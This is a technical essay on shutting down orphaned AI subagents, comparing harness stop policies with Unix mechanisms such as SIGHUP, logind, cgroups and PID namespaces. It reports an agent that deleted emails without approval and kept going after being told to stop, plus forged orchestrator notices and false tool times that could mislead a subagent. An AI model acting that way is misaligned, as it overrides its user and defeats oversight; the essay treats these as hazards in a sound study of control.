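Tmux and the older program screen instead keep a terminal open. A tmux server runs in its own session and provides pseudo-terminals for the shells and programs inside it. The user's window runs only a client that displays them. If the window closes, the client ends, but the programs keep their terminals and receive no hangup. The user can later attach a new client, even from another machine, and find the output and the prompt where they were.

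This last property matters a lot for a subagent. Nohup, disown and setsid keep A running but leave it with nobody to ask about its two contradictory tests. In tmux, A could print the question and wait until the user came back. Claude Code's background sessions offer something similar by letting the user return to a conversation.

### The dispute over leftover processes

Systemd is the init and service manager of most Linux distributions. Its login manager, logind, places the processes of each login in a control group called the session's scope. A control group is a kernel grouping that child processes inherit and that setsid does not change. When the `KillUserProcesses` option is on, logind ends everything in the scope at logout by sending SIGTERM and then SIGKILL. In May 2016, systemd version 230 changed the option's default from "no" to "yes".

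Under the new default, the traditional ways of marking a process to survive logout stopped working. Linux From Scratch, a guide to building a Linux system by hand, warned that logout would now kill processes even if they used nohup or setsid. Logout also ended tmux and screen sessions. An orphan stays in its old scope when it gets a new parent, so adoption does not protect it either.

The announcement quoted in Biebl (2016), in *[ANNOUNCE] systemd v230* described the replacement, which was to start a program with `systemd-run`. This command places the program under the user's own service manager, outside the scope of any one login. That manager normally ends after the user's last logout, so the user or an administrator has to enable "lingering" for the account to keep the manager running.

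According to Fedora's proposal to adopt the default, leftover processes use memory and processor time, hold on to devices such as the sound card, and keep other services running that would otherwise stop. The proposal acknowledged that the change broke a long-standing Unix tradition, but suggested that the tradition arose because systems could not reliably track a session's processes. It also favored requiring an explicit step because the system can log it and an administrator can control it.

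Lennart Poettering, one of systemd's main developers, presented the change as a security measure. In a message quoted in *systemd 230 change* (John, 2016), he argued that privileged code should enforce the life cycle of unprivileged programs instead of relying on them to behave well. His example was a bank with shared workstations, where an employee might unknowingly pick up a program that sends spam. He argued that logging out should end that program and that any exception should need the administrator's approval. John replied that the option was useful in specific situations but as a default would break far more uses than it served.

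A reply in Kamil (2016) pointed out that malware could start itself through `systemd-run`. This objection has some force because, according to the announcement, the default policy let users enable lingering for themselves without authentication, and a program running as the user could presumably do the same. But Biebl got a prompt for administrator rights when trying it, so practice varied. Where an administrator controls lingering, logging out of every session ends the user's programs, which nohup's critics could not guarantee before.

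Other objections concerned who should have to change. Adams (2016), in *systemd 230 change*, argued that killing programs designed to run after logout was over-zealous, and that systemd's developers should fix their cleanup instead of making thousands of users adapt. Tom Hughes replied that such a fix was impossible if programs had never had a way to indicate that they should keep running.

Programs could arguably already show that they meant to outlive a logout by ignoring SIGHUP. On the news site LWN, ewen (2016), in *SIGHUP for "session has gone away", not SIGTERM/SIGKILL*, argued that logind should have sent SIGHUP at logout, since tmux, screen and nohup had handled it correctly for decades. Another commenter, matthias, disagreed because programs also ignore SIGHUP for other reasons, for instance because a terminal window can close while the login continues, and because a program that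 catches the signal to save its data may fail to exit afterwards. A third, ras, replied that killing such programs only hides their bugs.

Matthias's point seems the stronger one for AI agents. A harness has good reason to catch SIGHUP so that it can save its conversation, but if it then hangs, it looks the same from outside as a subagent that someone wanted to keep running. `systemd-run` at least records, independently of the program's behaviour, that someone asked for the program to continue.

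Several distributions rejected the new default within weeks. Pitt (2016) reversed it for Debian on 29 May in *Re-disable logind's KillUserProcesses option by default*. Gilbert (2016) did the same for Gentoo that day in *sys-apps/systemd*, to prevent many complaints from tmux and screen users. Arch Linux also kept the old behaviour, according to LWN's report, quoted by pizza (2016) in *Distributors ponder a systemd change*.

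Fedora withdrew the change from its development version and put it through its formal approval process. *KillUserProcesses=yes by default* (Kurik, 2016) shows that Fedora accepted the change for version 25, postponed it to version 26, and closed the entry in 2019 because nobody had implemented it. A year later, Fedora's programme manager called the change abandoned.

In a version from January 2026, systemd's *logind.conf(5)* still gives "yes" as the default, with an exception for the root user. Debian documents its default as "no", and *Systemd Linger* (2026), written in July, confirms that recent Debian releases let processes continue after logout. So if the user of the running example puts the orchestrator in the background and logs out, the local agents normally keep working and incurring charges on Debian, but logind kills them on a system with systemd's default.

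A reader commenting on LWN's *Distributors ponder a systemd change* (2016) complained that nohup cannot express how long a process should live. The reader wanted some processes to last until the shell closed, some until the end of one session or of all sessions, and some forever. A subagent often needs to end when its orchestrator does, which is not on that list. Neither SIGHUP nor logind's cleanup at logout provides this, because both respond to the user leaving.

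## Should a subagent stop when its orchestrator is gone?

Ending every subagent together with its orchestrator would be simple. However, some subagents will be in the middle of work that somebody still needs, or that is dangerous to interrupt. A harness has four broad policies to choose from:

- It can stop the subagent at once.
- It can have the subagent wind down, which means bringing the work to a safe point and then stopping. A safe point is a state in which the affected systems function and from which somebody else could continue.
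- It can let the subagent carry on.
- It can pause the subagent and seek an adopter, such as another agent or the user.

Unix normally lets an orphan carry on, while Jido stops it unless the developer has chosen otherwise.

### Four cases

| | Stop at once | Wind down | Carry on | Pause and seek an adopter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only search | wastes the search so far | saves partial findings | may write a report nobody reads | keeps the findings in the session |
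| Half-finished database migration | may leave data in two formats | leaves the database usable | may take an irreversible step unchecked | may keep the database locked |
| Waiting for the orchestrator's answer | loses the question | records the question | waits forever or guesses | passes the question on |
| Monitor that should run for weeks | ends the checks silently | announces that the checks have ended | works if alarms have another destination | leaves a gap in the checks |

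A search changes nothing, so another agent can repeat it, but if the subagent has read 900 of 1,000 files when the orchestrator dies, stopping it wastes that work. The harness can save the conversation without calling the model again, but someone then has to extract the findings from a long transcript. One more model call could summarize the findings in half a page, which is worthwhile after a long search but hardly matters after a short one.

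Suppose a subagent is running a database migration that splits customers' full names into first and last names, in batches of 10,000. The orchestrator dies when 600,000 of a million records are done. The plan's last step deletes the old column of full names.

If the database treats each batch as a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all, stopping at once undoes only the current batch. If the website that uses the data still reads the old column, the subagent can safely stop after any batch. If the site has already switched to the new columns, 400,000 customers have no names on it, and the subagent has to finish the copying or switch the site back before it stops. It should not delete the old column in either case, because nobody is there to check the copy first.

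Pausing an orphaned subagent can be worse than stopping it. A subagent that pauses in the middle of a transaction may keep part of the database locked and make other programs wait. It needs to reach a safe point before it pauses, so pausing involves much of the same work as winding down.

In the running example, subagent A has found two tests that contradict each other. Suppose it asks the orchestrator which one is right, and the orchestrator dies before answering. If A winds down, it writes out the question, the names of the two tests and the changes it has made. If the harness pauses A instead, it keeps the session and passes the question to somebody else. The two policies have nearly the same result if the user can reopen a saved session and answer.

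The last subagent checks a website's error rate every ten minutes for three weeks. Its orchestrator may have finished on the first day as planned, so the orchestrator's absence is not a sign of trouble. The worst outcome is for the subagent to stop without notice, because the lack of alarms would make the website look healthy even if it wasn't. The subagent should keep running, but only if its alarms go somewhere other than the orchestrator. It also needs an end date and a spending limit.

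A harness cannot reliably tell these cases apart from outside. The orchestrator knows more when it starts the subagent and could choose a policy then, as a developer does with Jido's option. Deciding what should happen when nobody has chosen a policy is harder.

### The case for stopping by default

Once the orchestrator is gone, it can no longer correct its subagent's mistakes. If A guesses wrongly about the two tests, it will rewrite the code to fit the wrong one and base later changes on that. A user could in principle step in. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an open-source harness of the same name that lets a user open a subagent's session, read its history and give it new instructions. But the user has to know that the subagent exists and needs attention. Claude Code's agent view lists a user's background sessions but, according to Anthropic, has no separate rows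 for the subagents those sessions start.

An orphan also keeps spending money. Li and colleagues found no token budget in the coding agents they analyzed. Neely (2026) points out in *Governance earns its keep when it stops a successful-looking task* that a budget alert is not a spending limit, because someone has to read it. A hard limit partly answers this objection. Prime Agent's autonomous mode stops when it reaches a set limit on turns, tokens or time, and the harness adds up the usage of the first agent and all its descendants. But a limit only caps the waste, since an orphan with $50 left can still spend all of it on a report nobody wants.

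The subagent's work may also have lost its purpose, and how the orchestrator ended is evidence of whether it has. A user who cancels a task probably wants all of it to end, but a crash isn't evidence of what the user wants. The exit status doesn't always distinguish the two, because the kernel can send SIGKILL when memory runs out and a user can send the same signal by hand. A harness that records cancellations itself could stop subagents immediately after a cancellation and let them wind down after a crash.

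### The case for surviving by default

Stopping can throw away a lot of work. In one run with Prime Agent, an agent spent 85.5 hours looking for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps, and produced 19 validated records. Ending such a run because another process had crashed would be hard to justify.

Saved sessions weaken this argument, because a stopped subagent can resume later. But a saved conversation does not capture everything. When Prime Agent recovers a session, external processes and some Python objects must be recreated. In Claude Code, moving a session to the background can stop a shell command that is still running. The model in the background session may then run the command again, because it has no record that the command started. Rerunning a test suite only takes a few extra minutes, but rerunning a migration step could copy the same records twice.

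Another argument for letting a subagent continue is that stopping it could leave changes half-made. Neely accepts that a hard stop at the wrong moment is itself a failure, but concludes that the limit should stay and that someone should design the recovery in advance. A power cut can also end a subagent at any moment under any policy, so a migration that cannot survive an interruption is unsafe even while the orchestrator is running. The danger of half-made changes justifies giving a subagent time to wind down, but not letting it continue indefinitely.

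If nobody has chosen a policy, these replies support having the subagent save its session and stop within a fixed time. The argument for letting it continue is strongest where people start a session intending to leave it running.

### Sessions that people intend to leave

White argues in *Unix Isn't for Agents* that agents fit neither of the two modes Unix offers, the interactive program that ends when its terminal closes and the daemon that runs unattended. An agent may work for hours like a daemon, but it also holds a conversation and keeps a plan and a history. Its user should be able to disconnect and continue later from a phone.

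White runs Claude Code inside tmux on a cloud machine but considers this a hack, because tmux has to imitate a terminal to supply something the operating system lacks. White prefers the model used by BEAM, the virtual machine for Erlang, a programming language built for telephone switches. A BEAM process takes up about 2 kilobytes, has its own memory, can receive messages from any other process, and runs until it finishes or crashes. A user would attach to an agent by subscribing to its output and detach by unsubscribing, and the agent would keep running either way.

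Unix does allow a program to stay interactive after its user disconnects, so White overstates his case when he claims that it leaves no middle path. Tmux does this with ordinary kernel features, sessions and pseudo-terminals, though the user has to arrange it. BEAM lets an agent outlive a user's connection, but somebody still has to decide whether a subagent should outlive its orchestrator. Jido, which runs on BEAM, stops the child by default.

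A Claude Code session started in a terminal ends when the terminal closes, unless the user sends it to the background. If the user exits while subagents are running, Claude Code warns that their work will stop and offers to move the session to the background instead. With `nohup`, the user has to choose this before starting the program.

A supervisor, a background service on the user's machine, runs each background session as a separate process. A session that has finished, or has ended its turn with a question, counts as idle. After about an hour with nobody attached, the supervisor stops the idle session's process but keeps the conversation, and the session resumes when the user replies. A session with a scheduled task pending counts as working, so its process stays alive between checks.

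If the supervisor also dies, its sessions on macOS and Linux stop unless a new supervisor connects within about a minute. The sessions thus have a deadline for being adopted, but they can keep working until then. After the whole machine shuts down, a session that was making progress within the last 48 hours restarts when the user opens it or replies. When the user opens an older one, agent view first asks for confirmation. This is sensible because old work is less likely to still be needed.

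Claude Code also defines a safe point for code. When a background session has changed code in a separate copy of the project, Claude Code instructs the model to commit the changes before it finishes, and to push them to a branch if the project has a remote repository. The model may open a draft pull request, which proposes the changes for review, but it must not merge them or push to the main branch. This saves the work and leaves the step that affects other people to a person. The migration's safe point is similar, with the copied names saved and the old column still in place.

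In Prime Agent, a daemon owns the sessions of both orchestrators and subagents, whether or not a user is connected. A session can be running, idle, or inactive. An inactive session is one that the daemon has unloaded but can recover. Each session keeps its identifier and its parent's identifier through these changes, and messages to an inactive session wait in a queue. An orchestrator that has stopped running is therefore not necessarily gone, and a subagent can leave a report for it. But a subagent cannot tell from the queue whether the orchestrator will return, so one with a question could still wait for an answer that never comes.

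### A signal handler and a message to a model

When a Unix program catches SIGHUP, the kernel interrupts it and runs a handler, a function the programmer wrote in advance. The handler might save a file, close a database connection and exit. It runs the same code every time, so the programmer can test it, but it can deal only with situations the programmer foresaw. A general-purpose handler would close the connection after 600,000 records even if that left 400,000 customers without names.

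A stop message is text that the harness adds to the subagent's conversation. The model can read it together with the task and work out a safe point to stop this migration. But the model sees the message only at its next call, so if a command runs for forty minutes, the model won't see the message until the command ends, unless the harness interrupts it. The call also costs money and fails if the provider is unreachable, and the model may not follow the message.

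In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and told it not to act without approval. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent began deleting emails and continued after Yue told it to stop. Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. The system had apparently dropped the original instruction when it condensed the conversation to fit the model's context window. This is a single incident, but an orphaned subagent could lose an instruction to wind down in the same way during a long session, and it may have nobody watching who could intervene.

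Claude Code lets users stop a background session through the model or through the harness. Most replies to a working session join a queue for the model, but if a reply consists only of `/stop`, the harness stops the session at once without passing the reply to the model. A migration needs both routes, because the first allows for judgment and the second is reliable.

On Unix, a program such as logind stops a process by sending SIGTERM, waiting, and then sending SIGKILL. Li and colleagues, who tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, list a stop signal with a grace period among the protections that agents still lack. They call a mechanism missing if they found no counterpart in the documentation and literature they surveyed, so they may have overlooked one in some product. They argue that the harness has to enforce such protections, because a rule in the prompt reaches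 the model in the same input as the text the rule is supposed to control.

With an enforced grace period, an orphaned subagent could wind down in these steps:

1. The harness notices that the orchestrator has ended and prevents the subagent from starting further subagents.
2. It adds a notice to the conversation with the reason, the policy for this subagent and the time remaining.
3. The model uses the remaining time to reach a safe point and write a report.
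4. The harness saves the conversation and ends the subagent when the time is up, even if the model has not finished.

The last step, forced stopping, is a separate problem because it has to reach everything the subagent has started. The right length for the grace period depends on the task. A search needs seconds and a batch of records perhaps minutes, but a single database command can run for hours. The orchestrator could set the period when it starts the subagent.

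The harness, not the model, should track time. Li and colleagues found that a false date in a file changed none of the agents' decisions in 30 runs, because the agents checked the system clock, but they accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs. A subagent that relied on such a tool could stop too early or run past its deadline.

The notice also needs protection against forgery. In Codex CLI, a subagent's report could include a false sender line that looked the same as a real one. If a harness delivers notices as similar plain text, a web page the subagent reads could contain a convincing claim that the orchestrator is dead.

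### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

During the grace period, the result depends on the model's judgment. Companies that train these models publish guidance meant to shape that judgment, and some of it applies to unattended work.

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) generally holds uninstructed behavior to a higher standard than instructed behavior. A subagent that finishes copying a batch is following its instructions, but one that decides by itself to reverse the 600,000 finished records should have a stronger reason, unless the task allowed for that. Anthropic also wants Claude to make clear where it is not fully helping with a task, so a subagent that winds down should list the steps it has left undone.

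These are general principles, and applying them to a lost orchestrator is an inference. *Claude's Constitution* says Anthropic may issue more specific guidelines, for example on "particular tool integrations or agentic workflows". The preface to its online version warns that Claude's behavior might not always match the document's ideals, which is another reason for the harness to enforce the time limit.

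OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need sound judgment for cases their instructions do not cover, but should still respect what people intend and accept human oversight. An orchestrator's death mid-task will often be a case the subagent's instructions do not cover.

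The new version also adds a principle of cooperating when humans monitor, correct or stop the model, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The principle plainly favors obeying a user who says stop. It is less clear whether the principle applies to a notice that a harness generates automatically, since no person sent it, although a person may have set the rule behind it.

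General guidance may not settle the hardest choices. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz's (2026) main new criticism is that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The migration becomes difficult once the website has switched to the new columns, because finishing the copy and switching the site back are both defensible. A developer who prefers one should say so in the task message.

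### Waking a subagent that is waiting

The Unix rule for stopped processes transfers to agents better than the other hangup rules. When a process group becomes orphaned with a stopped member, the kernel sends its members SIGHUP to notify them of the loss and SIGCONT to wake them. A subagent waiting for an answer from a dead orchestrator is in much the same position as a stopped process. The harness should tell the subagent that its orchestrator is gone and call its model again.

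The kernel will not do this for A, because A's harness is sleeping until a message arrives and has not been paused by a signal. If A is waiting for its answer on a pipe, it normally gets end-of-file when the orchestrator dies, but if it is waiting for a message in a daemon's queue, it gets nothing. The daemon therefore has to record which subagents are waiting and for whom.

The order of the two signals is worth copying too. The kernel sends SIGHUP first, so the signal is already pending when SIGCONT resumes the process. The harness can add its notice before it calls the model. If the harness reported only that the request had timed out, A might ask the dead orchestrator again or guess which test is right.

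The default response should differ, however, because SIGHUP would by default end A and lose its question. A harness can instead ask A to write the question down, then offer it to the user or another adopter. If nobody takes it up in time, the harness can save A's session and stop A.

Subagents that are not waiting are less urgent to handle. The search can receive the notice at its next model call and save its findings. The monitor can continue if somebody has declared that it should and its alarms can go elsewhere. If A has subagents of its own, they still have a living parent and can continue. When A stops, the harness has to wake any of them that are waiting for it.

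## How can a whole tree of processes be stopped?

When a subagent's grace period runs out, the harness has to stop the subagent and everything it has started. If the harness kills only subagent A (4101) in the running example, the test suite (4102) gets a new parent and keeps running.

A parent process could kill its children before it exits, but *The Unix process API is unreliable and unsafe*, an essay about Linux, explains why this can't be relied on. A parent killed with SIGKILL cannot clean up, and SIGKILL is sometimes the only way to end a program that hangs. A parent with limited time for its own cleanup also has to use SIGKILL on its children, which then leave their own children behind.

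Something other than the dying process therefore has to stop the tree. Linux has several mechanisms for this, and they differ in which descendants they miss.

### Process groups

A caller can signal a whole process group by passing kill the group's number with a minus sign. Sending SIGKILL to -4100 ends the orchestrator, A and the test suite at once. This also works after the orchestrator has died, because orphans stay in their group.

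The signal does not reach processes that have moved to another group or session, and there are often good reasons to move them. A's harness might start each command in a new group so that it can stop a slow command together with its children. If it starts the test suite this way, a signal to group 4100 ends A but not the tests.

Process groups do not nest, so a program that puts its children in a new group to keep track of them removes them from its parent's group. processx, a library for starting programs from the statistics language R, has this problem. It starts each program in a new session and later kills that program's group. If the program also uses processx, its children are in sessions of their own, so the kill signal does not reach them.

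### The parent-death signal

Kerrisk (2022) recounts in *once upon an API* that in 1997 Richard Gooch proposed that Linux send a child process a signal when its parent dies, the converse of SIGCHLD. A process requests this with the prctl system call and chooses which signal to receive. If A requests SIGTERM, it receives that signal even if the orchestrator crashes, and its harness can save the conversation before exiting.

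The request covers only the process that makes it. According to the Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_PDEATHSIG(2const)*, the setting normally survives exec, but a new child starts without it. The test suite therefore keeps running unless A has arranged a parent-death signal for it too. If every process in the tree requested the signal, the death of one would kill its children, then their children. But shells don't request it, and agents run many commands through shells.

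There is also a race at start-up. The new child has to call prctl after the fork. If the orchestrator dies before that call, its death comes too early to trigger the signal, and the child may never receive it.

A fork of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, deals with this by calling getppid immediately after prctl. If getppid returns 1, the child assumes that init has adopted it and sends itself SIGTERM. This check misses a dead parent on a desktop with a per-user init. In a container where the agent itself is PID 1, the check would terminate every child even though the parent is alive. It is safer to record the parent's PID before the fork and check whether getppid still returns it.

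The signal can also arrive too early, because "parent" here means the thread that created the child, not the whole process. Go's runtime, for example, sometimes ends a thread while the program continues. A harness written in Go could lose a subagent this way unless it keeps the thread alive.

### Recorded PIDs and pidfds

A harness can write down the PID of every process it starts and later kill the processes on the list. The list may be incomplete, because A can crash after starting a process but before recording it, and most of the programs A runs do not report their own children.

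The kernel also reuses PIDs. Suppose the test suite, with PID 4102, ends and a database server later gets the same PID. A cleanup program working from an old list would kill the database. Checking the command name first reduces the risk, but the process can still end and another can take its PID between the check and the signal.

A parent does not have this problem with its own children, because a child that has ended keeps its PID until the parent waits for it. The Quine worker that noted its children's PIDs before calling exec could still use them safely afterwards, because it was still their parent.

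Other processes can use a pidfd, a file descriptor that refers to one particular process. According to the Linux man-pages' *pidfd_send_signal(2)*, it is a stable reference, so a signal sent through it cannot reach a later process with the same PID. The orchestrator can get a pidfd for A in the same call that creates A and pass it to a supervising program, which can then stop A safely without being its parent. However, the supervisor can't use that pidfd to stop the test suite.

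processx has another way to find descendants. It puts a random marker in the environment variables of the first process, which children inherit, and later searches all running processes for the marker. This finds orphans and processes that have changed session. It misses a program that started with a cleared environment, and macOS may prevent one process from reading another's variables.

### A subreaper that kills what it adopts

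A subreaper adopts its orphaned descendants, so it can also kill them. It adopts even those that have left their original process group, according to a jmmv.dev post about Bazel, a tool for building software.

Ray, a framework for running Python programs across many machines, has used this method. On each machine a daemon called the raylet starts worker processes, whose code may start further processes. Leftover processes can hold on to the memory of expensive graphics processors. Ray's *Lifetimes of user-spawned processes* describes two older settings for removing them:

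- With `kill_child_processes_on_worker_exit`, which is on by default, a worker kills its direct children when it exits. This does not cover grandchildren and does not work if the worker crashes.
- With `kill_child_processes_on_worker_exit_with_raylet_subreaper`, which is off by default, the raylet kills all of a dead worker's descendants, even after a crash. This takes up to ten seconds.

The raylet keeps a list of the workers it has started. When one of its children dies, the raylet looks for any other children that are not on the list and sends them SIGKILL. Killing a process orphans its children, so the raylet then adopts and kills those, and works its way down the tree.

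This method can kill processes that should keep running. If a program started by a worker exits while the worker is still running, the raylet would adopt that program's children and kill them. Ray therefore marks each worker as a subreaper too, so that the worker adopts the children instead and they can keep running until it dies.

Ray now has a third setting, which puts each worker in its own process group and signals the group when the worker exits. Ray's *Lifetimes of a User-Spawn Process* still listed this setting as off by default in January 2026. The setting is now on by default, and Ray has deprecated the subreaper method. Unlike the subreaper, the new default misses processes that call setsid, but it also works on macOS and other POSIX systems. It may cause fewer surprises too, because the subreaper setting changes how workers handle SIGCHLD and can interfere with code that waits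 for its own children.

Ray's documentation calls these mechanisms a last resort and tells developers to manage their processes properly. The warning matters more for agents because a subagent could send an email or delete a database column in the ten seconds before the raylet finds it.

A subreaper can also die, and its adopted processes then go to the next adopter, which may not kill them. A subreaper may also never catch up with a program that keeps forking.

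### Control groups

Processes stay in their control group even if they call setsid or lose their parent, and logind uses these groups to clean up at logout. The groups form a tree. Writing 1 to a group's `cgroup.kill` file makes the kernel send SIGKILL to every process in that group and in all groups below it (Heo, 2015, *Control Group v2*).

A process cannot avoid being killed by forking quickly. The original patch by the kernel developer Christian Brauner marks the group before killing its members. The kernel checks for the mark at every fork and kills any child created in the meantime before it can run any of its program.

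A harness could create one group for the whole run and a smaller group inside it for each subagent. It could then stop A and the test suite together while leaving the orchestrator running. It should put A in its group before A starts any work, because moving a process later does not move its existing children.

A process can leave its group if it has write access to the destination group and to the nearest group that contains both the destination and its current group. The harness should therefore keep control of that containing group. A subagent that runs under the same user account as the harness may have enough access to move itself.

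Work that a subagent hands to a daemon also escapes, including any tests that A's model starts with `systemd-run`.

When an orchestrator dies, a supervisor outside its group has to notice and write to `cgroup.kill`, because the kernel does not do this automatically. The supervisor can then check `cgroup.events` to confirm that no live process remains. It can instead use `cgroup.freeze` to pause the whole tree, preferably once the subagents have reached a safe point, while it looks for an adopter.

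### PID namespaces

A PID namespace can be used to stop a whole tree of processes without a supervisor. When its init process dies, the kernel kills every other process in the namespace, and no new ones can start there. According to the Linux man-pages, a process's PID namespace is fixed when the process starts, so a process cannot leave by changing its group, session or parent.

Processes in the namespace can send its init only signals for which the init has a handler, so a subagent cannot kill it by accident. A process in a surrounding namespace can still kill it with SIGKILL.

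If the orchestrator is the init, its subagents get no chance to reach a safe point when it dies. A harness can instead give each subagent its own namespace and stop one by killing that namespace's init. The orchestrator is then outside the namespaces, so its death does not necessarily end the subagents. Similarly, the `unshare` command can start a program in a new namespace, and the namespace's processes keep running after `unshare` ends unless the user has added `--kill-child`, according to the manual page in Debian (2026).

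The parent-death signal can close this gap. The harness can request that the namespace's init receive SIGKILL when the orchestrator dies. When init dies, the kernel kills every other process in the namespace, so the signal only needs to reach a direct child. Work handed to a daemon outside the namespace keeps running.

### Tying a process's life to a handle

Some systems let a program set another process to end when a handle closes. A handle is a reference that the system closes when the process holding it dies. Windows does this with job objects, which are containers for processes. According to Microsoft's *Job Objects*, a process cannot leave a job once it has joined, and its children join by default. If the job has the kill-on-close option, closing the last handle ends every process in it. If an orchestrator holds the only handle, Windows therefore ends its whole tree when it exits, even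 if it crashes.

Since Windows 8, jobs can be nested, unlike Unix process groups. Microsoft's *Nested Jobs* explains that a new child process joins every job in its parent's chain, so a subagent can create a job for its own commands without removing them from the orchestrator's job.

Windows jobs also have exceptions. A developer can allow child processes to leave the job, and processes that a program creates through the management interface `Win32_Process.Create` do not join the job. If any other process holds a copy of the job's handle, the job continues after the orchestrator exits.

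FreeBSD has a version of fork called pdfork, which returns a descriptor for the new process. According to FreeBSD's *PDFORK(2)*, closing the last copy of the descriptor kills the process with SIGKILL, unless the parent set the `PD_DAEMON` option. Ordinary fork needs no such option for a child to outlive its parent. FreeBSD also does not reuse the PID while the descriptor is open. But the descriptor refers to only one process, so closing it does not end that process's children.

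Linux gained a comparable option in 2026. *The first half of the 7.1 merge window* (Corbet, 2026) reports that kernel developers accepted a flag called `CLONE_PIDFD_AUTOKILL`, and Linux 7.1 came out on June 14 (Linux Journal, *Linux Kernel 7.1 Officially Released with New NTFS Driver, Intel FRED*, 2026). A parent that creates a child with this flag receives a pidfd, and the kernel sends the child SIGKILL when the last copy of that pidfd closes. A pidfd that another program opens separately for the same child does not keep the child alive.

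The parent sets the flag in the call that creates the child, which avoids the start-up race that the parent-death signal has. But according to the change log in the Linux kernel's *kernel/linux.git/fs/pidfs.c, branch v7.1.8* (2026), the flag ties only one child's life to the pidfd. If the orchestrator died, A would be killed but the test suite would keep running, unless A had started the suite with the same flag.

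The proposal met objections, which Corbet (2026) describes in *As ye clone(), so shall ye AUTOREAP*. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, pointed out that a user could kill a program running with higher privileges in the middle of a sensitive operation. The final version lets ordinary users set the flag only if the child can never gain new privileges, and otherwise requires administrator rights in the caller's user namespace.

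The kernel developer Ted Ts'o suggested sending SIGHUP first, then SIGTERM after a delay, and SIGKILL only if the program did not exit. The delay would help a subagent in the middle of a database migration. The flag as merged sends only SIGKILL, so if a subagent needs to shut down gracefully, the harness has to arrange this before it closes the pidfd.

### Testing the critique of the process API

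*The Unix process API is unreliable and unsafe* calls a process "leaked" when nobody on the system is both responsible for killing it and able to do so without risk of killing another process. The essay argues that every orphan is therefore leaked, because only a parent can safely use a PID. It also argues that most remedies fail because they require every program in the tree to cooperate, and that a guarantee should depend only on the program at the top.

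Process groups, parent-death signals and lists of PIDs can stop a whole tree only if the processes in it cooperate. This is a particular problem with agents, because a model writes new commands as it works. It may well use `setsid` to start a web server that has to stay up after a command returns. The server then escapes the harness's process group, even though nobody intended any harm.

The claim that every orphan is leaked does not hold for a process in a control group, because whoever manages the group can end the process through `cgroup.kill` without knowing its PID or being its parent. The essay considers control groups in the form of a service manager that starts programs on request, and objects that these programs no longer inherit the caller's input, output, environment and resource limits. However, an administrator can delegate part of the control-group tree to a user. A harness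 running as that user can then start a subagent with an ordinary fork and place it in a separate group, and the subagent keeps everything it would normally inherit.

The essay gives three objections to containers: they are hard to start from ordinary code, they need either administrator rights or a user namespace, which can break debuggers, and each needs an extra init process. These are serious drawbacks for a shell that starts thousands of short commands. They matter much less for a subagent, which may run for an hour and make dozens of paid model calls. The harness's developers also have to write the start-up code only once. The need for special rights is still an obstacle on some machines.

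The essay's remedy is a helper program called `supervise`, which acts as a subreaper and kills all its descendants when the program that started it exits. To catch a process that keeps forking, it leaves the dead copies as zombies so their PIDs stay occupied. Eventually no PIDs are left, the process cannot fork again, and `supervise` kills the last copy. Until then, other programs on the machine may also be unable to start new processes. `cgroup.kill` solves the same problem without using up PIDs.

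The essay's long-term proposal is a Linux flag that kills a process when its last pidfd closes, and `CLONE_PIDFD_AUTOKILL` comes close to this. The essay notes that a child could still leak processes of its own, and suggests PID namespaces as one possible basis for a solution. A harness can combine the two by setting the flag on a namespace's init, much as it can with the parent-death signal. Linux does not clean up a process tree by default, as the essay says, but it can if the harness sets this up before the subagent starts.

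### Which mechanisms end A and its tests?

The table assumes that the harness has set up each mechanism in advance and that A started the test suite in the ordinary way.

| Mechanism | What triggers it | A (4101) | Test suite (4102) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGKILL to group 4100 | somebody sends it | ends | ends if it is still in the group |
| Parent-death signal for A | the orchestrator's death | ends, unless its harness catches the signal and continues | keeps running |
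| Recorded PIDs or pidfds | somebody signals each process | ends | ends only if somebody recorded it |
| Subreaper that kills | the subreaper's next check | ends | ends after A |
| `cgroup.kill` for the run | somebody writes to the file | ends | ends |
| PID namespace with the orchestrator as init | the orchestrator's death | ends | ends |
| `CLONE_PIDFD_AUTOKILL` for A | the orchestrator's death | ends | keeps running |

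The subreaper here could be the daemon (PID 3900) that started the shell. When the orchestrator dies, SIGCHLD goes to the shell and not to the daemon, so the daemon has to check for new children at intervals. Once it has found and killed A, it does get a SIGCHLD and can look for the test suite immediately.

Control groups, namespaces whose init has died, and the new flag all use SIGKILL, so they are best used at the end of the grace period.

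### What B's host would have to provide

These mechanisms act only on processes that the local kernel manages. They cannot stop subagent B, whose processes run on another machine, or anything A has started through a network service, such as a rented cloud machine.

B's host can use a control group or a container to end the commands that B runs there. To stop B together with the rest of the orchestrator's work, it would also need:

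- a record of which run each session belongs to, including any sessions that B starts, under an identifier that the service never reuses
- a stop request that covers every session in the run and blocks new ones while it takes effect
- a confirmation once no session in the run is active
- a way to detect that the orchestrator has gone

The last of these is the hardest to provide. On a single machine, processx can start a supervisor that checks every 200 milliseconds whether the parent is still running. If it isn't, the supervisor sends SIGTERM to the children it has on record, waits up to five seconds, and then uses SIGKILL. B's host cannot look up a process on the user's machine, so the orchestrator's harness would have to send that host regular messages.

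Suppose the harness sends a message every 30 seconds, and the host tells B to wind down after five minutes without one. A short network failure then does not stop B, but B can keep spending money for five minutes after the orchestrator dies. A shorter limit would save money but stop more subagents whose orchestrators are merely offline, because the host cannot distinguish an offline orchestrator from a dead one. The messages also show only that the harness is running. If the orchestrator is one of several objects in the harness's process, the harness has to stop sending messages for that orchestrator when it ends.

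The start-up race can also occur with a remote service. The orchestrator may send a request to start B and then die before it receives B's identifier. If the service relies on the orchestrator to register B afterwards, B will never be recorded as part of the run. The request that starts B should therefore include the run's identifier and the time limit, so that the host can stop B even if the orchestrator never contacts it again.

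## Do today's agent tools leave processes behind?

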